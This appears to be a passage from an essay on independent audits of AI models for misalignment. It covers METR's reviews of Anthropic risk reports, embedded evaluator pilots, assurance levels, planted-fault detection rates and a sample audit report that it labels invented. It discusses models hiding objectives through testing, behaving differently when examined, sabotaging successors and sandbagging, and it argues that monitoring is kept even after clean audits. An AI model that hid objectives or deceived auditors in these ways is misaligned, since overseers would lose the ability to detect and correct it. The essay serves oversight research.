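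METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the effect of redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, whereas nobody outside Gujarat's old system could tell how much the auditors had left out.

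OpenAI's terms are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the promised access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet the commitment made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The review resembles Gujarat's back-checks, except that the company being checked agreed to the terms.

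Proposals to make auditors more independent include some of the measures that worked in Gujarat. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says assessors should not accept payment that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the developer. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option and recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly.

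The open letter also asks companies to admit several assessors and let them say where they disagree. This could help with the shortage of natural faults. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately. One finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so its detection rate for natural faults is about 60%. If 12 is 60% of the total, the model has about 20 faults. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain unfound. This estimate assumes the teams' misses are independent. If both tend to find the same easy faults, more than four remain.

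### From an audit to a decision

Davis-Besse and the Nimrod showed that decision-makers need to know what an analysis leaves out. AI developers now publish long risk reports and ask outsiders to review them, and these reviews have already exposed gaps between evidence and conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the results.

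METR's October review was similar. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's argument but did not inspect the models.

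Nobody gave the Nimrod's safety case this kind of scrutiny before the ministry accepted it. But people can keep relying on a favourable conclusion after the reason for it no longer holds. If the main reassurance is that models are not capable enough to be dangerous, it will weaken as developers release more capable ones, even if no audit finds anything new.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI, and suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine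 the organisation more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The levels are useful for showing how much the auditors had to take on trust, but less useful for judging what the auditors would have found. Two teams with the same access could have detection rates of 20% and 90%, and a reader who saw only "AAL-2" could not tell them apart. The NRC's green ratings for Davis-Besse had a similar weakness. An assurance level would be more informative if it were reported with a detection rate and the statement of coverage that Barez and colleagues recommend.

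Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors should try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Specific claims make it harder to treat a narrow result as broad reassurance. For example, an assessor can check the claim that "the model showed no tendency to sabotage its successors in these tests", but not the claim that "the model is safe".

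Aircraft engineers also plan for the cracks that inspectors miss, and AI developers have begun to do something similar. Anthropic's August risk report considers what would happen if its models had unnoticed misalignment. The company thinks that catastrophic harm, if such misalignment were pervasive, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", for example by monitoring. The principle carries over, but nobody has a formula for how long a hidden objective would stay harmless, whereas engineers can calculate how many flights it takes for a missed crack to become dangerous.

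### Frequent updates and cheap tests

A crack grows gradually in a part that otherwise stays much the same, but a developer can replace a whole model overnight, or change the software and instructions around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Anthropic's August report has a coverage date of 15 July, before the company released Claude Opus 5, so a reader in September could not assume the report's conclusions applied to the newest model. Unlike a pipe, a model may also behave differently when someone is examining it.

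In other ways a model is much easier to inspect than a reactor. Auditors who have the weights can read every one of them, so no part of the model is physically out of reach, as the centre of the lid was at Davis-Besse. If they also control the software and settings, they can repeat a test exactly. The engineers in Gujarat had to return to a factory within a couple of weeks because pollution changes. A second AI auditor could rerun a fifth of the first one's tests months later, provided the developer kept the old version and gave the second auditor access to it.

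Researchers can also plant faults in AI models cheaply. Few engineers could afford the 299 cracked specimens needed to demonstrate a 99% probability of detection, but AI agents could plant 299 different behaviours in copies of a model, and other agents could search for them. Developers could also slip altered models into routine audits without telling the auditors, who would then be no more alert than usual. Researchers have tested a hospital's ordinary screening in a similar way, by slipping in mammograms that showed cancer.

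A larger trial gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate, but the planted faults are still artificial. Researchers would need to vary how they plant faults and check whether the detection rate falls as the method becomes more like ordinary training. If the rate stays steady, that would be some evidence that the results apply to real models.

### When partial evidence is better than none

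A developer that gave up on interpretability would still have to decide whether to release its models, and would have to rely mainly on behavioural tests, which also have gaps. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that better behavioural tests cannot close the most serious of these gaps. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as one that never had it, so behavioural tests have zero probability of detecting the objective. Seth and Sankarapu think such tests are often good enough to measure bias or show that a model has a certain ability, but cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

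Governments nevertheless increasingly expect evidence on such questions. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and examined seven closely. Under all seven, outside assessors had too little access to check every kind of claim. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" an AI system's output, but does not specify how accurate the interpretation must be. California dropped a proposed requirement for outside safety determinations from its AI law, but kept the requirement for claims about catastrophic risk.

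Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not support the claim. They add that a fragile claim may still be true. They don't think interpretability can close the gap by itself yet. They propose limiting how much weight laws give to behavioural evidence, and adding three kinds of internal evidence to voluntary tests before release: probes, activation patching, and comparisons of the model before and after training.

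This is a good argument for interpretability audits, provided that they find some faults that behavioural tests miss and that the developer does not drop other safeguards because of a clean result. Suppose 1,000 models have passed a behavioural audit and 53 of them are dangerous. Monitoring stops half of the 53 before they do harm, so about 26 do harm. An interpretability audit catches 27% of the 53, or about 14, and leaves 39.

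The extra audit reduces the number of models that do harm from 26 to about 19 if developers keep the monitoring. If the clean results persuade them to stop monitoring, all 39 do harm. The outcome is then worse even though everyone has better information, because confidence rose by more than the evidence justified.

More generally, let x be the share of the remaining dangerous models that the new audit catches. Let m be the share of dangerous models that get past the other safeguards before the audit, and m′ the share that get past them afterwards. The audit reduces harm only if

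m′(1 − x) < m

In the example, x is 0.27 and m is 0.5, so m′ must be below 0.5/0.73, or 68%. A developer could relax its monitoring slightly, but not abandon it, and still be better off. If the interpretability audit finds only models that the behavioural audit would have caught, x is zero and any relaxation makes things worse.

Partial audits are dangerous mainly when they find nothing wrong. When an audit finds signs of deception, developers have a reason to investigate, however little of the model the auditors examined. An AI developer would repeat the mistake of the Mihama reactor's owner if it used a clean scan to justify less monitoring without knowing how often the scan misses problems.

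### Rewriting "no deception found"

Auditors can make this mistake less likely by writing fuller reports. Suppose an outside team spends a month examining a model and summarises the result as "no deception found". The table shows a fuller report of the same audit. All the details are invented.

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Scope | We looked for deliberate false statements to users and developers. We did not look for sabotage, deliberately low test scores or faults in the software around the model. |
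| Coverage | We ran 20,000 test conversations, all in English. We used probes at six of the model's 80 layers and checked 4,000 of two million autoencoder features. We don't know what share of possible deception this covers. |
| Detection | In a blind trial with the same methods, we found 24 of 30 different planted forms of deception and accused none of 20 harmless models. We have no detection rate for natural deception. |
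| Access | The developer gave us the weights but only some of the training records. It redacted two passages of this report, and neither affects our conclusion. |
| Expiry | The result applies to version 3.1 with its current instructions and tools. It lapses after 90 days, after any further training, or if anyone finds a new form of deception in a related model. |
| Decision | The result supports continued use inside the company with the present monitoring. It does not support reducing the monitoring or letting the model work unsupervised. |

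The estimated detection rate from the blind trial is 80%, with a 95% lower bound of 64%. These figures already combine coverage and POD, so readers can put them directly into the formula for the remaining risk. The last row of the next table covers the case where the team finds natural deception at only half the lower-bound rate.

| Detection rate | Risk left if p = 1% | Risk left if p = 10% | Risk left if p = 50% |
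|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (estimate from planted faults) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 64% (lower bound) | 0.4% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 32% (half the lower bound) | 0.7% | 7.0% | 40% |

Auditors cannot supply the prior, p, from the audit alone, so they should show the result for several values. The company then has to decide how much risk it will accept for each use. Suppose it puts the prior at 10% and will let a model work unsupervised only if a clean audit brings the chance of deception below 1%. The audit would need a detection rate of about 91%, and even the 80% estimate falls short. To demonstrate 91% with 95% confidence, the team would have to find every one of 32 different planted faults, and it would still need evidence that natural deception is no harder to find.
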